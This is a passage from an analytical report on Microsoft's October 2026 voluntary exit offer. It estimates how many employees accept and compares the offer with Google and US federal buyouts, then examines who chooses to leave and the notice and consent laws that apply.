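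Microsoft could afford all of this without cutting staff. Its revenue for the June quarter was $90 billion, up 18 percent from a year earlier. ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026) reports that its share price, which had been falling in the spring, reached a record in October. Investor pressure is therefore a weaker explanation for the October offer than for the July layoffs.

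### Three explanations for the offer

A Microsoft spokesperson told John that the company wanted "the right talent in the right places" and did not intend to shrink its workforce significantly. Kanchwala reports that Microsoft also said the offer did not mean it needed fewer people. Another spokesperson told OPB that AI was not driving the buyouts, and Coleman did not mention AI in her memo.

The terms support the claim that Microsoft was not trying to shrink much. If it had wanted many people to leave, it could have offered better terms than standard severance, as it did in the spring. The claim about "the right places" is less convincing, because Microsoft chose the teams but not the individuals, and it can't know in advance whether a team will lose two people or twenty. The spokesperson also mentioned "engaged talent", which fits the design better. If an employee stays mainly because she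 would lose money by resigning, the offer gives her a reason to go, and her manager can then use the salary to hire someone with different skills.

Whether Microsoft refills the vacant jobs will be better evidence of the offer's effect than anything the company has said so far. Leaving them empty would make the offer a staff reduction, whatever its stated purpose, while refilling most of them would change the mix of staff.

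The investment bank KeyBanc saw the offer as an effort to protect profit margins while infrastructure costs rise. Millward cites the bank's estimate that revenue per employee rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in a year. The $1.5 million figure is right for fiscal 2026, but the $1.1 million figure seems to be from fiscal 2024. Revenue per employee in fiscal 2025 was about $1.24 million, so the one-year increase was about 20 percent.

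Margins are a plausible motive, but this offer alone can do little for them. If 3,000 people left and were not replaced, and each had cost Microsoft $200,000 a year, the company would save $600 million a year. The $115.9 billion of property and equipment, spread over eight years, would add about $14.5 billion a year to its costs, and the saving would offset about 4 percent of that. Including the 4,800 July layoffs and the 2,600 to 3,000 retirements would raise the offset to about 15 percent. KeyBanc's explanation therefore fits the year's three rounds together better than the October offer alone.

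John reports that some economists see the offer as part of a wider shift at large technology companies towards fewer workers and more equipment. Microsoft's accounts show such a shift, with spending on property and equipment rising from about $283,000 per employee in fiscal 2025 to $520,000 in fiscal 2026. Almost all of the increase came from higher spending rather than from having fewer employees. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000 employees, the 2026 figure would still have been about $508,000.

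Phillips, the Seattle University economist, did not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing. He pointed out that Microsoft had about 144,000 employees in 2019 and 228,000 in 2024, and that it still had close to 220,000 after announcing about 20,000 layoffs. By his figures, the company has kept nearly all of its growth from those five years. So far, Microsoft has added equipment much more than it has cut its workforce.

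Microsoft can want different skills and lower staff costs at the same time, and its spending on equipment gives it a reason to watch both. The company's denial that AI is driving the offer is credible if it means that software is not about to take over 60,000 jobs, but less so if it means that AI has nothing to do with the offer, given the pressure on staffing costs that Smith acknowledged in 2025.

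The offer could also be a first step towards more layoffs. Windows Central pointed out that large companies often offer voluntary exits before layoffs, and that Microsoft's April offer came before its July cuts. One earlier case is weak evidence of a pattern, and Microsoft had planned changes at Xbox and in its commercial business that would have required cuts anyway. But Microsoft told reporters that the October offer was not a substitute for layoffs, and did not rule them out.

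## How many people leave: a company's target against employees' choices

When Microsoft announced the January 2023 layoff, it had already decided to cut 10,000 jobs. In October 2026, it decided only how many employees could take the voluntary exit offer. The number who leave will depend on what share of them accept.

With a pool of 60,000, each percentage point of take-up adds 600 departures. The table compares three possible results with the earlier rounds. Its last column shows the take-up rate at which the October offer would match each earlier round's departures.

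| Round | Jobs cut or people leaving | Share of the workforce at the time | October take-up needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 layoff | 18,000 | 14% | 30% |
| January 2023 layoff | 10,000 | 4.5% | 17% |
| 2025 layoffs | About 15,000 | 6.6% | 25% |
| Spring 2026 retirement programme | 2,600 to 3,000 | 1.1% to 1.3% | 4% to 5% |
| July 2026 layoff | About 4,800 | 2.1% | 8% |
| October 2026 offer at 3% take-up | 1,800 | 0.8% | |
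| October 2026 offer at 5% take-up | 3,000 | 1.3% | |
| October 2026 offer at 30% take-up | 18,000 | 8.1% | |

If Microsoft's forecast of under 5 percent is right, the offer will remove a smaller share of the workforce than any of the layoffs in the table. It will have about the same effect as the retirement programme, although the offer's pool is nearly seven times as large.

Layoff targets aren't exact either. Microsoft cut about 1,000 more jobs than the maximum it set in 2014, a difference of 6 percent. But the highest published estimate for October is six times Microsoft's own upper figure.

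### Why one estimate is 18,000 and the other under 3,000

Millward estimated 18,000 by assuming that employees would accept the October offer at about the same rate as the retirement programme, which was Microsoft's only comparable buyout when he wrote on the day of the announcement. A company spokesperson later told John that similar programmes in the industry have "around a three to 5% uptake", which "feels accurate to us". Hood told staff she expected "very few people" to accept, "because of the growth opportunities here at Microsoft".

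The spring programme offered richer terms, and many of the people eligible for it were close to retiring. These two factors account for more of the difference than Hood's explanation does, and hers makes the company look better.

A 60-year-old employee at level 65, with ten years of service and a salary of $208,000, might plan to retire in a year. The spring programme would have paid him 39 weeks' salary, or $156,000, so leaving a year early would have cost him $52,000 in pay. The 42-year-old Windows engineer earns the same salary but expects to work for another 20 years. Under the more likely of the two reported formulas, she would get 16 weeks' pay, or $64,000. She would lose money by accepting unless she found a similar job within about four months, and she might lose unvested stock as well.

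In addition, many of the employees most likely to accept an offer had already left through the spring programme. About 6,000 eligible employees turned that programme down, and any of them who received the October email had already refused better terms. Some may have changed their minds after the July layoffs, but there is little reason to expect 30 percent of a much younger and broader group to accept.

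Microsoft has an incentive to forecast few departures, since a low number reassures customers and the staff it wants to keep. The results of other large buyouts provide a partial check on its forecast.

### Take-up at Google and in the US government

Google began offering voluntary exits to US employees in selected divisions in January 2025. Its chief people officer, Fiona Cicconi, later told staff at a meeting that 3 to 5 percent of the targeted groups had accepted, according to People Matters and eMarketer's *Google slashes management layers, sharpens efficiency push*. HR Grapevine's *'Quite successful'* (2025) reports about 5 percent. These articles describe the same meeting, so they are one piece of evidence.

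Google's range is the same one Microsoft's spokesperson gave for the industry. Microsoft may well have had Google in mind. If so, Google's result supports the forecast but doesn't independently confirm it.

The US government's buyout was much larger. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees a "deferred resignation", which let them stop working but stay on the payroll until 30 September. An employee who accepted in early February would receive nearly eight months' pay.

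The administration hoped that as many as 10 percent of federal employees would accept the offer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk ‘Buyout’ Accepted by More Than 20,000 Federal Workers* (2025). Two days before the original deadline, about 1 percent had accepted. A court case then delayed the deadline, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported a final count of about 75,000. That was 3.3 percent of the 2.3 million civilian employees, which is within the range Microsoft cites.

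Agencies made similar offers over the following months, and the total roughly doubled. Published counts of it differ:

- The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told Fortune (2025) that about 154,000 people had taken the deal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put the resignations at 6.7 percent of the workforce.
- Congress's auditor counted nearly 144,000 people accepted in the first half of 2025, according to GovExec's *GAO report offers new details on the workers agencies lost last year* (2026).
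- OPM's *Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real* gives 139,928, or 6.1 percent. Some people who signed up may not have left in the end.

The take-up rate among eligible employees must have been higher than any of these percentages, because the government excluded jobs in national security, immigration enforcement and public safety, and agencies could exempt others. For example, if a quarter of the workforce was ineligible, 139,928 acceptances would be about 8 percent of eligible employees.

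Fear of dismissal probably raised the number of employees who accepted. They did so while the administration was planning to eliminate jobs like theirs, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Days after the first offer closed, the administration fired tens of thousands of recently hired staff, so people who received a later offer knew that those who stayed could be fired. Most Microsoft employees have only Coleman's general warning of "more changes ahead". Xbox staff know that their division plans further cuts, so a larger share of them could accept.

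The federal case also shows how late people decide, since the number who had accepted rose from about 20,000 to 75,000 in little more than a week. Even if Microsoft had published its own number at the end of November, that would have been a poor guide to the final figure.

Microsoft's forecast is therefore plausible for a broad offer on ordinary terms, though two employers are a small sample. If 8 percent of the October pool accepted, as in the federal example, 4,800 people would leave Microsoft. That equals the number of jobs it cut in July and is far fewer than 18,000.

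### Departures that would have happened anyway

Some people who accept would have resigned or retired soon without the offer. Cicconi said that Google's takers included people who wanted a career break or time to look after family members, and some of them might have left without a payout a few months later. To find how many departures a buyout adds, a company has to choose a period and subtract the people who would have left during it anyway from the number who accepted.

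That calculation needs an attrition rate, which Microsoft does not give in its 2026 annual report. Horwitz (2000), in *Retention and Recruitment Acceptance Rates Remain High*, reported 7.4 percent for fiscal 1999 and 9.6 percent for fiscal 2000, about half the industry average at the time. Those figures come from the dot-com boom and are of little use for estimating the 2026 rate. The following example assumes 8 percent a year.

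At that rate, 4,800 of the 60,000 eligible employees would ordinarily leave each year, or 2,400 in the six months from 31 December 2026 to 30 June 2027. The number of departures added by the offer would be the number of acceptances minus 2,400 if all of those people took it, or minus 1,200 if only half did.

| People who accept | Added departures by June 2027 if half the expected leavers accept | Added departures if all of them accept |
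|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 600 | None |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 18,000 | 16,800 | 15,600 |

In the first row, subtracting 2,400 expected leavers from 1,800 acceptances gives a negative number. This means that at least 600 expected leavers would not have taken the buyout, not that the buyout would have reduced departures. All 1,800 acceptances could still have come from people who were about to leave.

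The table's estimates depend on the attrition rate, which falls in a weak job market because fewer people resign. At 5 percent a year, 1,500 of the eligible employees would be expected to leave in those six months without the offer, so 3,000 acceptances would add at least 1,500 departures instead of 600.

The length of the period over which departures are counted matters just as much. Someone who accepts the offer but had already planned to retire in September 2027 counts as an added departure in June but not in December. Over all of 2027, the 4,800 expected departures exceed the 3,000 acceptances that Microsoft treats as its upper limit. By the end of that year, the offer might not have increased total departures at all, although Microsoft would have paid severance to everyone who accepted.

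The offer may also have kept some people at Microsoft longer. An employee who was ready to resign in early November had a good reason to wait until 31 December and collect the money.

The federal buyout probably added a large number of departures, though political pressure may have pushed people out anyway. Its 6.7 percent take-up was only slightly above the government's 5.9 percent attrition in 2023, and MyJoyOnline quotes Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, as saying that such turnover "would not be unusual" in normal times. But if the buyout had only paid people who were leaving anyway, total departures, apart from firings, would have stayed close to the normal level, which at 5.9 percent is about 136,000 a year. GovExec reports that about 317,000 people left in 2025, roughly 177,000 of them outside the programme. Firings account for some of these departures,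 but they made up only about 19 percent of departures at the largest agencies in the first half of the year.

An extra departure reduces the workforce only if the employer leaves the job empty. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, identified 20,557 later hires as replacements for people who took deferred resignation, or 14.7 percent of the participants by OPM's count. OPM, which was defending its own programme, argued that this figure was probably too high. If Microsoft refilled the same share of 3,000 departures, it would fill about 440 jobs. It could easily refill more, because it has kept recruiting, while the government had a hiring freeze with limited exceptions.

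### Microsoft's headcount since 2014

Microsoft's year-end headcount shows the scale of that recruiting. The data site TickerLeague lists the full series. Its latest figure matches the annual report, and its earlier ones match Stock Analysis' *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* and Macrotrends' *Microsoft*. The last column includes only the large layoffs described above.

| 30 June | Employees | Change over the year | Jobs cut in large layoffs that fiscal year |
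|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 128,000 | +29,000 | |
| 2015 | 118,000 | −10,000 | About 19,000 |
| 2016 | 114,000 | −4,000 | Up to 7,800 |
| 2017 | 124,000 | +10,000 | |
| 2018 | 131,000 | +7,000 | |
| 2019 | 144,000 | +13,000 | |
| 2020 | 163,000 | +19,000 | |
| 2021 | 181,000 | +18,000 | |
| 2022 | 221,000 | +40,000 | |
| 2023 | 221,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2024 | 228,000 | +7,000 | |
| 2025 | 228,000 | 0 | About 6,000 |
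| 2026 | 223,000 | −5,000 | About 9,000 |

Microsoft's headcount fell in only three of the twelve years after June 2014. In every year with a large layoff, it fell by less than the number of jobs cut or did not fall at all. Even in fiscal 2015, when the company cut about 19,000 jobs, it ended the year with 10,000 fewer employees.

Phillips was describing this pattern when he said Microsoft has been hiring while laying people off. He compared the change in headcount since 2024 with about 20,000 announced layoffs, but that total includes the 4,800 cuts Microsoft made in July 2026, after its latest headcount. Over the two years to June 2026, Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in large layoffs while headcount fell by 5,000. New hires must have exceeded all other departures by about 10,000, or somewhat less if some people whose jobs were cut moved to other roles at the company.

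Total hiring would have been much higher. At the assumed 8 percent attrition rate, about 36,000 people would have resigned or retired over those two years, and Microsoft would have needed about 46,000 recruits to end up with 223,000 employees. At that hiring pace, it could replace 3,000 people in about seven weeks.

The mix of jobs can change even when total headcount barely does, as GeekWire found for fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2026, product research and development lost 3,000 people, sales and administration lost 1,000 each, and operations stayed at 89,000. The October offer covers many product, finance and human resources teams, so its effect may be easier to see in the headcounts for those categories than in the company's total.

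A useful starting point for estimating the next count, in June 2027, is roughly 212,000, which is 223,000 minus the July layoffs, the retirements and up to 3,000 people who accept the October offer. A much higher count would mean that Microsoft had hired more people than it lost through ordinary attrition.

### Whether buyouts replace layoffs

*Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the October offer as part of an attempt to control labour costs "while avoiding layoffs", but Microsoft has not promised to avoid them. A buyout can replace a layoff only if the company wants to cut a certain number of jobs and enough people in suitable jobs volunteer.

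Google cut 6 percent of its workforce in 2023. More than 1,400 of its employees later signed a petition calling for buyouts instead of mass layoffs, according to Entrepreneur, and in the same week Google offered voluntary exits to its platforms and devices team. By late summer 2025, eMarketer was reporting that voluntary exits had replaced blanket layoffs in ten Google divisions.

Google's buyouts did not replace every layoff. The HR Digest also lists targeted layoffs, which it doesn't date, in the Android and Pixel teams. Those teams belong to the platforms and devices division, which had a buyout too. The buyouts could not have matched the 2023 layoff in size, because 3 to 5 percent of employees in selected groups took them, whereas the layoff cut 6 percent of the whole company. Google seems to have moved from one very large layoff to a combination of buyouts and smaller layoffs.

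The federal programme also had both outcomes. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs cancelled a mass layoff because enough workers had left. Other parts of the government went ahead with firing newer employees within days of the first buyout. Departures can also exceed an employer's target. The Social Security Administration wanted to shrink by 7,000 people but lost over 400 more than that, counting departures of every kind, and then had to reassign hundreds of employees to answer its public phone line.

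Xbox will be the clearest test at Microsoft because it has both a buyout and a published target for job cuts. It had about 14,400 employees left after the July layoffs and expects to cut about 1,600 more jobs by June 2027. If all of those employees were eligible, 3 percent take-up would produce about 430 departures and 5 percent about 720. Reaching the target through the buyout alone would take 11 percent. In practice the required rate is higher, because the offer is limited to four countries and Xbox will need to refill some of the jobs people leave. The division will still need layoffs to reach its target unless its take-up is more than double Microsoft's company-wide forecast or ordinary resignations make up the difference.

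## Who leaves: managers' selection against self-selection

At 5 percent take-up, about 720 people would leave Xbox, and they would probably not be the same 720 managers would have laid off.

### Microsoft chooses the teams, employees make the choice

The heads of Microsoft's organisations limited who could take the offer by choosing which teams would participate. Microsoft says performance was not a factor, so a manager in a participating team could not withhold the offer from her best engineer or send it only to her weakest.

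Microsoft has not said publicly whether it can turn down an employee who accepts the offer, or keep one past 31 December. The nearest guide is the spring retirement programme, which had a single separation date that nobody could extend, according to Avier Advisors (2026). If the October offer works the same way, a manager who wants to keep an employee can only try to persuade them to stay, for example with a promotion or a larger stock award. Employees reportedly have seven days to withdraw their signature, which gives the manager a little more time if the manager learns of the decision within that period.

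An employer can also try to influence who leaves by how it presents the offer. When Google offered buyouts in 2025, senior vice president Nick Fox wrote in a memo to employees who were performing well, "I really (really!) hope you don't take this". He recommended the offer to people who disagreed with the strategy, lacked energy for the work or were "having difficulty meeting the expectations of your role". *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) quotes the memo. Coleman's October memo addressed people considering a future outside Microsoft, regardless of their performance. Fox's approach is clearer, but a strong employee with a better job waiting has no financial reason to decline the buyout.

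### Two engineers with the same severance

An employee who thinks only about money accepts a buyout when the severance (S) plus what she expects to earn elsewhere (O) is greater than what she would earn by staying (W).

The hypothetical Windows engineer and a colleague on her team are both at level 64, with eight years of service and a salary of $208,000. Under the more likely pay formula, both would get 16 weeks' pay, or $64,000. A rival company has offered the engineer a job at $220,000, starting in January. The colleague has no offer and expects to search for nine months before finding a job at $180,000. The table compares their choices over 2027, leaving out tax and stock.

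| | Engineer with a rival offer | Colleague without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pay from staying (W) | $208,000 | $208,000 |
| Severance (S) | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Pay from a new job (O) | $220,000 | $45,000 |
| Total from accepting (S + O) | $284,000 | $109,000 |
| Gain or loss from accepting | +$76,000 | −$99,000 |

The engineer accepts the exit offer and the colleague stays. If the rival company is a good judge of engineers, Microsoft has paid $64,000 to lose the better of the two, an example of adverse selection.

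A larger payment would not solve the problem. The colleague would need more than $163,000, about 41 weeks' pay, to accept, which is above the 39-week maximum. The engineer would collect the same amount for taking a job she already preferred.

The engineer would also gain $12,000 by moving without severance, so she might well have resigned anyway. For people who can start a new job in January, the payment changes the decision only if that job pays between $144,000 and $208,000. They would turn down a lower-paying job even with the severance and take a higher-paying one without it. A buyout therefore adds departures among employees whose outside prospects are decent but slightly worse than their current job. The most sought-after people are likely to be among those who accept, but many of them would have left anyway. If employees look five years ahead instead of one, the $64,000 is worth only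 $12,800 a year, and the range narrows to between $195,200 and $208,000.

Not all employees have another job lined up when they receive the exit offer, but Moran, the employment lawyer, told Munis that they can use the waiting period to find one before they decide. They could see how their job search went in the six weeks before the reported deadline, then sign or stay accordingly, which makes the self-selection stronger than it would be if everyone had to decide on the first day.

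### Fear of dismissal, stock, the job market and visas

Moran also expected buyouts to appeal to underperformers who fear being fired, and an employer may be glad to lose them. Staying is worth less to them than their salary suggests. Suppose the colleague thinks Microsoft may dismiss him for poor performance at the end of March 2027 without severance, as it did to some employees in early 2025. He would then earn only $52,000 that year. Based on the figures in the table, he should accept the buyout if he thinks the chance of dismissal is above about 63 percent.

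Fear of a layoff gives him much less reason to accept. Even if he knew that Microsoft would lay him off at the end of March, he would do slightly better by waiting. He would receive $116,000, made up of $52,000 in salary and about the same $64,000 in severance, compared with $109,000 if he accepts now. Because Microsoft set the October package equal to its standard severance, the offer gives a financial incentive only to people who expect to leave without severance. Employees who expect a layoff would also have a financial incentive to accept if they believed later packages would be worse.

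Some Microsoft employees believed this in the spring. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises the company's customers, wrote that many long-serving staff took the retirement offer to mean that they should accept it or be cut without a package. The firm relied on LinkedIn posts and Reddit discussions, which are a poor sample of the workforce. It also expected sales staff to leave through performance plans without severance, but when Microsoft cut sales jobs in July, it did so through a layoff that included severance.

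Unvested stock usually reduces adverse selection, since companies tend to give their largest awards to the people they most want to keep. If the engineer has $200,000 of stock vesting evenly over 2027, and vesting continues for only six months after she leaves, she loses $100,000 by accepting, which turns her $76,000 gain into a $24,000 loss. If vesting continues for the twelve months that Ingham cites, she loses none of that stock. A rival that badly wants her can also replace the lost shares with its own, so unvested stock deters the strongest employees from leaving less than these losses alone would.

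A weak job market reduces the number of people who accept an exit offer, because fewer have somewhere to go. It probably also raises the share of exceptional engineers among those who accept, since employers that are hiring little can still make room for them. But a weak market can also increase the fear of dismissal. Glassdoor's chief economist, Daniel Zhao, said that companies were pushing people out more aggressively because so few were leaving voluntarily, partly by "raising the bar for performance reviews", as quoted in HR Grapevine's *Incentivized exits* (2026). An exit offer in a weak market can therefore attract both the people a company most wants to keep and the people it least wants, while those in between stay.

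Employees on work visas who leave could lose their right to stay in the US as well as their pay. The H-1B, a temporary US visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship. Its holders generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. Someone who left Microsoft on 31 December would have until about 1 March. This deadline gives engineers a strong reason to stay unless they have a new employer ready to file the paperwork, in which case it is a small obstacle.

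An immigration dispute may instead have pushed some visa holders towards leaving. On 8 October, eighteen days before Microsoft made its exit offer, the US Labor Department suspended Microsoft and seven other companies from the programme through which employers begin sponsoring many foreign workers for permanent residence. *Microsoft's 60,000 Worker Buyout Adds to H-1B Visa Uncertainty* (Blake, 2026) lists the eight companies, which do not include Amazon or Meta. A Microsoft engineer whose sponsorship had not yet begun could now have a better chance of a green card at either of those two.

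Visa holders are a large enough group to matter. Microsoft received 6,258 H-1B approvals in fiscal 2025, and it told critics that 80 percent of its roughly 6,000 petitions were to extend or change the status of existing employees. These figures cover only one year's filings, so they don't show how many visa holders Microsoft employs or how many received the October offer.

### Professors, teachers and federal employees

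Few studies show whether the better or the worse employees accept a buyout, because researchers rarely have a measure of each person's work, though education is a partial exception.

The University of California, short of money in the early 1990s, made three rounds of early-retirement offers to its older staff. The offers added years of service to their pension calculation and included some cash. Nearly 2,000 professors left. Pencavel (2001), in *The Response of Employees to Severance Incentives*, compared eligible professors who accepted with those who refused, and found that larger payments made acceptance more likely. This supports the idea that employees weigh severance against the value of staying, even in a profession whose members often care a great deal about the work itself.

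His evidence applies better to Microsoft's spring programme than to the October offer. The professors were near the end of their careers, and many had tenure, so few needed to fear dismissal. The university could also partly make up for a bad loss by bringing retired professors back to teach part-time, whereas Microsoft reportedly can't, for two years, rehire anyone who accepts.

*Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim, 2014) examines how an early retirement programme affected the quality of teaching. In the early 1990s, Illinois let older teachers buy up to five extra years of age and service credit towards their pensions, and many experienced teachers retired within two years. The study compares changes in maths and reading scores at schools that had many experienced teachers before the programme with changes at schools that had fewer. If the programme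 had removed the best teachers, scores at the first group of schools should have fallen relative to the second.

Pupils' test scores did not fall after the teachers retired, and they probably rose, most clearly in schools with poorer pupils. This is good evidence that losing many experienced people at once need not harm an organisation's work. It is weaker evidence about selection, because the result depends on both who left and who replaced them. The teachers who retired may have been less effective than those who stayed, or their replacements may have been unusually good.

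A school can also cope with departures more easily than a software company can. A new teacher starts in September with a new class and an established curriculum. An engineer who has maintained part of Windows for eight years may be the only person who knows why it works as it does, and her replacement could need months to learn it. And the Illinois teachers were choosing mainly between work and retirement, so rival employers had little influence on who left.

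The 2025 federal resignations covered a much wider range of ages and occupations, which makes them more like the October offer. OPM and Congress's auditor counted the people who left, but their totals don't measure how well those people had done their jobs. The effects on particular agencies are better evidence, but the Social Security Administration's shortage of phone staff shows a failure to control where departures happened, not that its best people had left. Fear of dismissal was also far stronger in the government than in most of Microsoft, so the federal programme may have attracted more people with poor outside prospects.

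### Designing an offer when the employer can't see everything

In *The Efficient Mechanism for Downsizing the Public Sector*, Jeon and Laffont (1999) studied what a government should offer its workers when it wants fewer of them but can't observe how productive each one is. Workers compare what their current job is worth to them with what they expect in the private sector, and both amounts can depend on their ability. The best scheme in this model is a menu of options, each combining a probability of keeping the job with a payment. Workers reveal something about themselves by the option they choose.

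A menu might let each of the two engineers keep the job for certain with no payment, accept a 50 percent chance of losing it in return for $20,000, or leave for certain with $64,000. The choice depends on how much each would lose by leaving, W minus O. The colleague would lose $163,000 a year before any payment, so even a small risk of losing his job means a large expected loss, and he keeps it for certain. The engineer would gain $12,000 a year before any payment, so she leaves with the $64,000.

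Changing the payments can't reverse this, because the colleague always has more to lose from a lower chance of staying and so will never choose a riskier option than the engineer does. A voluntary scheme based only on payments for leaving therefore can't help Microsoft keep her and lose him. At most, it can treat them alike, for instance by excluding their whole team from the offer.

Microsoft has to change the value of staying instead. A stock award that paid the engineer an extra $80,000 in 2027 would outweigh her $76,000 gain from accepting, so she would stay. This works only if her manager knows she is worth the award. Microsoft is better placed to know this than the government in the model, because its managers review performance every year. But they usually can't see whether someone has an outside offer, so they may give retention awards to people who had no plans to leave.

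Coleman's April memo gave managers more freedom to reward high performers by separating stock awards from cash bonuses. Larger awards reduce the risk that these employees will accept later buyouts such as the October offer, whether or not Microsoft intended the two to work together.

### Managers also make mistakes in layoffs

Managers often don't choose between individuals in layoffs, so all this counts less against buyouts than it would if they chose well. When Microsoft wound down phone engineering in Oulu or cancelled a game, it cut strong and weak employees together. The federal government went further and fired recently hired employees largely because they had the least legal protection.

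Managers have information that could make a layoff more accurate than a buyout in selecting who leaves, such as who fixes the difficult faults and who misses deadlines. The risk of lawsuits also helps because it forces managers to give reasons. But managers can favour the most visible or agreeable employees, and lawyers may prefer criteria that are easy to defend over those that best predict future performance.

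Managers also don't know who wants to leave. Suppose a team of ten must lose two people, and one member is secretly planning to resign in February. A manager who lays off two others in December will have seven people by spring instead of eight. A buyout gives the person who already wants to go a reason to say so before layoffs are decided. But because employees choose whether to leave, managers can't use what they know about the team to decide who goes.

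The strongest employees can also leave after a layoff. The engineer with a $220,000 offer doesn't need a buyout to take it, and watching colleagues lose their jobs may prompt her to start looking.

### How the next employer reads the departure

The way someone leaves a job can also affect their prospects afterwards. *Layoffs and Lemons* (Gibbons and Katz, 1991) argues that because an employer knows more about its staff than outsiders do, other employers suspect that it kept the better workers when it could choose whom to lay off. When a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job, so other employers can't infer anything about a worker's ability from the loss. If this reasoning is right, people who lose their jobs in layoffs should find work more slowly and for lower pay than similar people from plants that closed.

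Gibbons and Katz tested this with US government surveys of displaced workers from January 1984 and January 1986. Laid-off workers did have longer unemployment and larger pay losses than workers whose plants had closed. The pay difference for white-collar workers was about 5 percent, or roughly $10,000 a year on the engineer's salary. Krashinsky (2002) offered another explanation in *Evidence on Adverse Selection and Establishment Size in the Labor Market*. Plants that close tend to be small and to pay less, so their workers have less pay to lose. Some of the gap may therefore not be due to stigma.

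The stigma should vary between Microsoft's layoffs. An employee whose studio closed can point to the closure as the reason, much like the plant workers. Someone who was one of two people cut from a team of ten will find it harder to show that performance wasn't the reason, particularly in 2025, after Microsoft had dismissed other employees for performance. But a hiring manager in Seattle has seen so many technology layoffs that he or she may infer little about a candidate from one more.

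A voluntary exit removes most of the reason for suspicion. Employers can't tell what a manager thought of someone from the fact that she received the offer, and they can infer only a little from her accepting it, since poor performers who fear dismissal also have a reason to leave. That inference would be stronger at Google, where Fox publicly recommended the buyout to people who were struggling. The engineer avoids the question because her new employer hired her before she resigned. A colleague who accepts without another job lined up will have to explain a gap, but "I took a voluntary offer" is a better explanation than "they chose me", and an employer can check that the offer existed.

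### What the team exclusions protect, and the risk with Copilot

Since Microsoft apparently can't stop an individual from accepting the offer, its main way to avoid losing people it wants to keep is to exclude whole teams. John calls the exclusions "a rough map" of where the company wants to keep staff, namely in running its data centres, selling to businesses and keeping customers secure.

In sales, Microsoft is protecting relationships that take years to build. An account manager knows what a customer bought, what it complained about and which discounts it got last time. Directions on Microsoft warned customers in the spring that their account manager might leave in the middle of a contract renewal, with nobody ready to take over. It also worried about losing the staff who approve special terms and remember hundreds of earlier concessions. If one of them leaves on 31 December, a customer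 renewing in January could have to explain its history to someone new.

In security, a few specialists may understand a particular system or type of attack, and one badly timed departure could leave a weakness unfixed for longer. Managers can exclude those specialists from a layoff, but not from an exit offer made to the whole team.

The exclusions protect Microsoft's control over departures more than employees' jobs. Microsoft can still cut sales staff whenever it wants, as the July layoffs showed, and excluded employees can still resign. In the earlier example, a security engineer with a $220,000 offer gains from moving even without severance, so exclusion would make no difference. It would help keep an engineer with a $190,000 offer.

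The decision to include Copilot is harder to explain on these grounds. AI engineers can find new jobs more easily than most people in the industry, so many of them may be able to accept the offer without risking a long search. The most sought-after could leave anyway, as the example shows, but if everyone is paid on the same date, people who would have left at different times over a year may leave together. The head of Copilot may still have good reason to take part, for example if the team now needs different skills from those it hired for two years ago.

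Small teams are most at risk. If 5 percent of employees accept, each deciding independently, a team of ten loses half a person on average, but about 9 percent of such teams lose two or more. If all 60,000 eligible employees worked in teams of ten, that would be roughly 500 teams. The real number could be higher, because colleagues who share a difficult manager or a cancelled project tend to leave together. A sensible manager planning a layoff would avoid cutting the only two people who understand a system, but in the buyout both can sign on 9 December without knowing what the other has decided.

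## Notice, consent and the staff who remain

An employee who signs Microsoft's separation agreement agrees to leave and, as is usual with severance, gives up most legal claims against the company. Signing also changes which employment laws apply, because some protect only people whose employer ended their job, while others apply whenever an employer pays a group of people to give up claims.

| Rule | Layoff | Voluntary exit |
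|---|---|---|
| US federal notice | 60 days, if enough jobs go at one site | None |
| Washington State notice | 60 days, for 50 or more job losses | None |
| US release of age-discrimination claims, offered to a group | 45 days to consider, seven to revoke | The same |
| UK collective consultation | At least 30 or 45 days, from 20 redundancies | Depends on the scheme |
| Washington unemployment benefit | Usually available | Doubtful |

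### Sixty days' notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 requires US employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff to the affected employees or their union, the state and the local government. A layoff counts as a mass layoff if at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the staff there. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each affected employee up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

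The WARN Act counts only an "employment loss", which excludes voluntary departures, retirements and dismissals for cause. Microsoft therefore owes no notice to people who accept the October offer, and they don't count towards the threshold for a later layoff. An employer that cuts 520 of the 3,000 jobs at a site through layoffs must give notice. If 40 people take a buyout first, it needs to lay off only 480, or about 16 percent of the staff, and federal law no longer requires notice.

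This would not work in Washington. Since July 2025, the state's own law has required 60 days' notice when an employer lays off 50 or more people, so the 480 would still get notice. The state law also leaves out voluntary departures.

The law can treat a departure as voluntary even when the alternative is bleak. In 2008, DHL was closing its U.S. domestic delivery business, and many of its Chicago-area employees took a severance package. In *Ellis v. DHL Express* (2011), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that they had left voluntarily. Without counting their departures, there were too few job losses to require notice.

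The practical difference for Microsoft's employees is small, because there are 66 days between the emails of 26 October and the last day of work. The public loses more, because the October offer doesn't require Microsoft to list the occupations of the people leaving, as its 2025 layoff notices to Washington State did. Reporters could use those lists to check Microsoft's statements about cutting managers. Without one, outsiders may never learn how many of the people who accept the offer are engineers.

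### Forty-five days to consider, seven to revoke

The dates of the spring programme fit the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act, which also covers US employees aged 40 or over who give up age-discrimination claims under the October offer. They have 45 days to consider the offer and can sign sooner, but Microsoft can't shorten the seven days they have to revoke after signing, even if they agree to it.

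If 26 October counts as the first day, 9 December is the 45th. The 45-day rule probably explains the deadline that Avier Advisors reported, but this is an inference, since Ingham mentions no law when describing the timeline. The match is also inexact, because US courts usually leave out the first day when they count a period, which would put the 45th day on 10 December.

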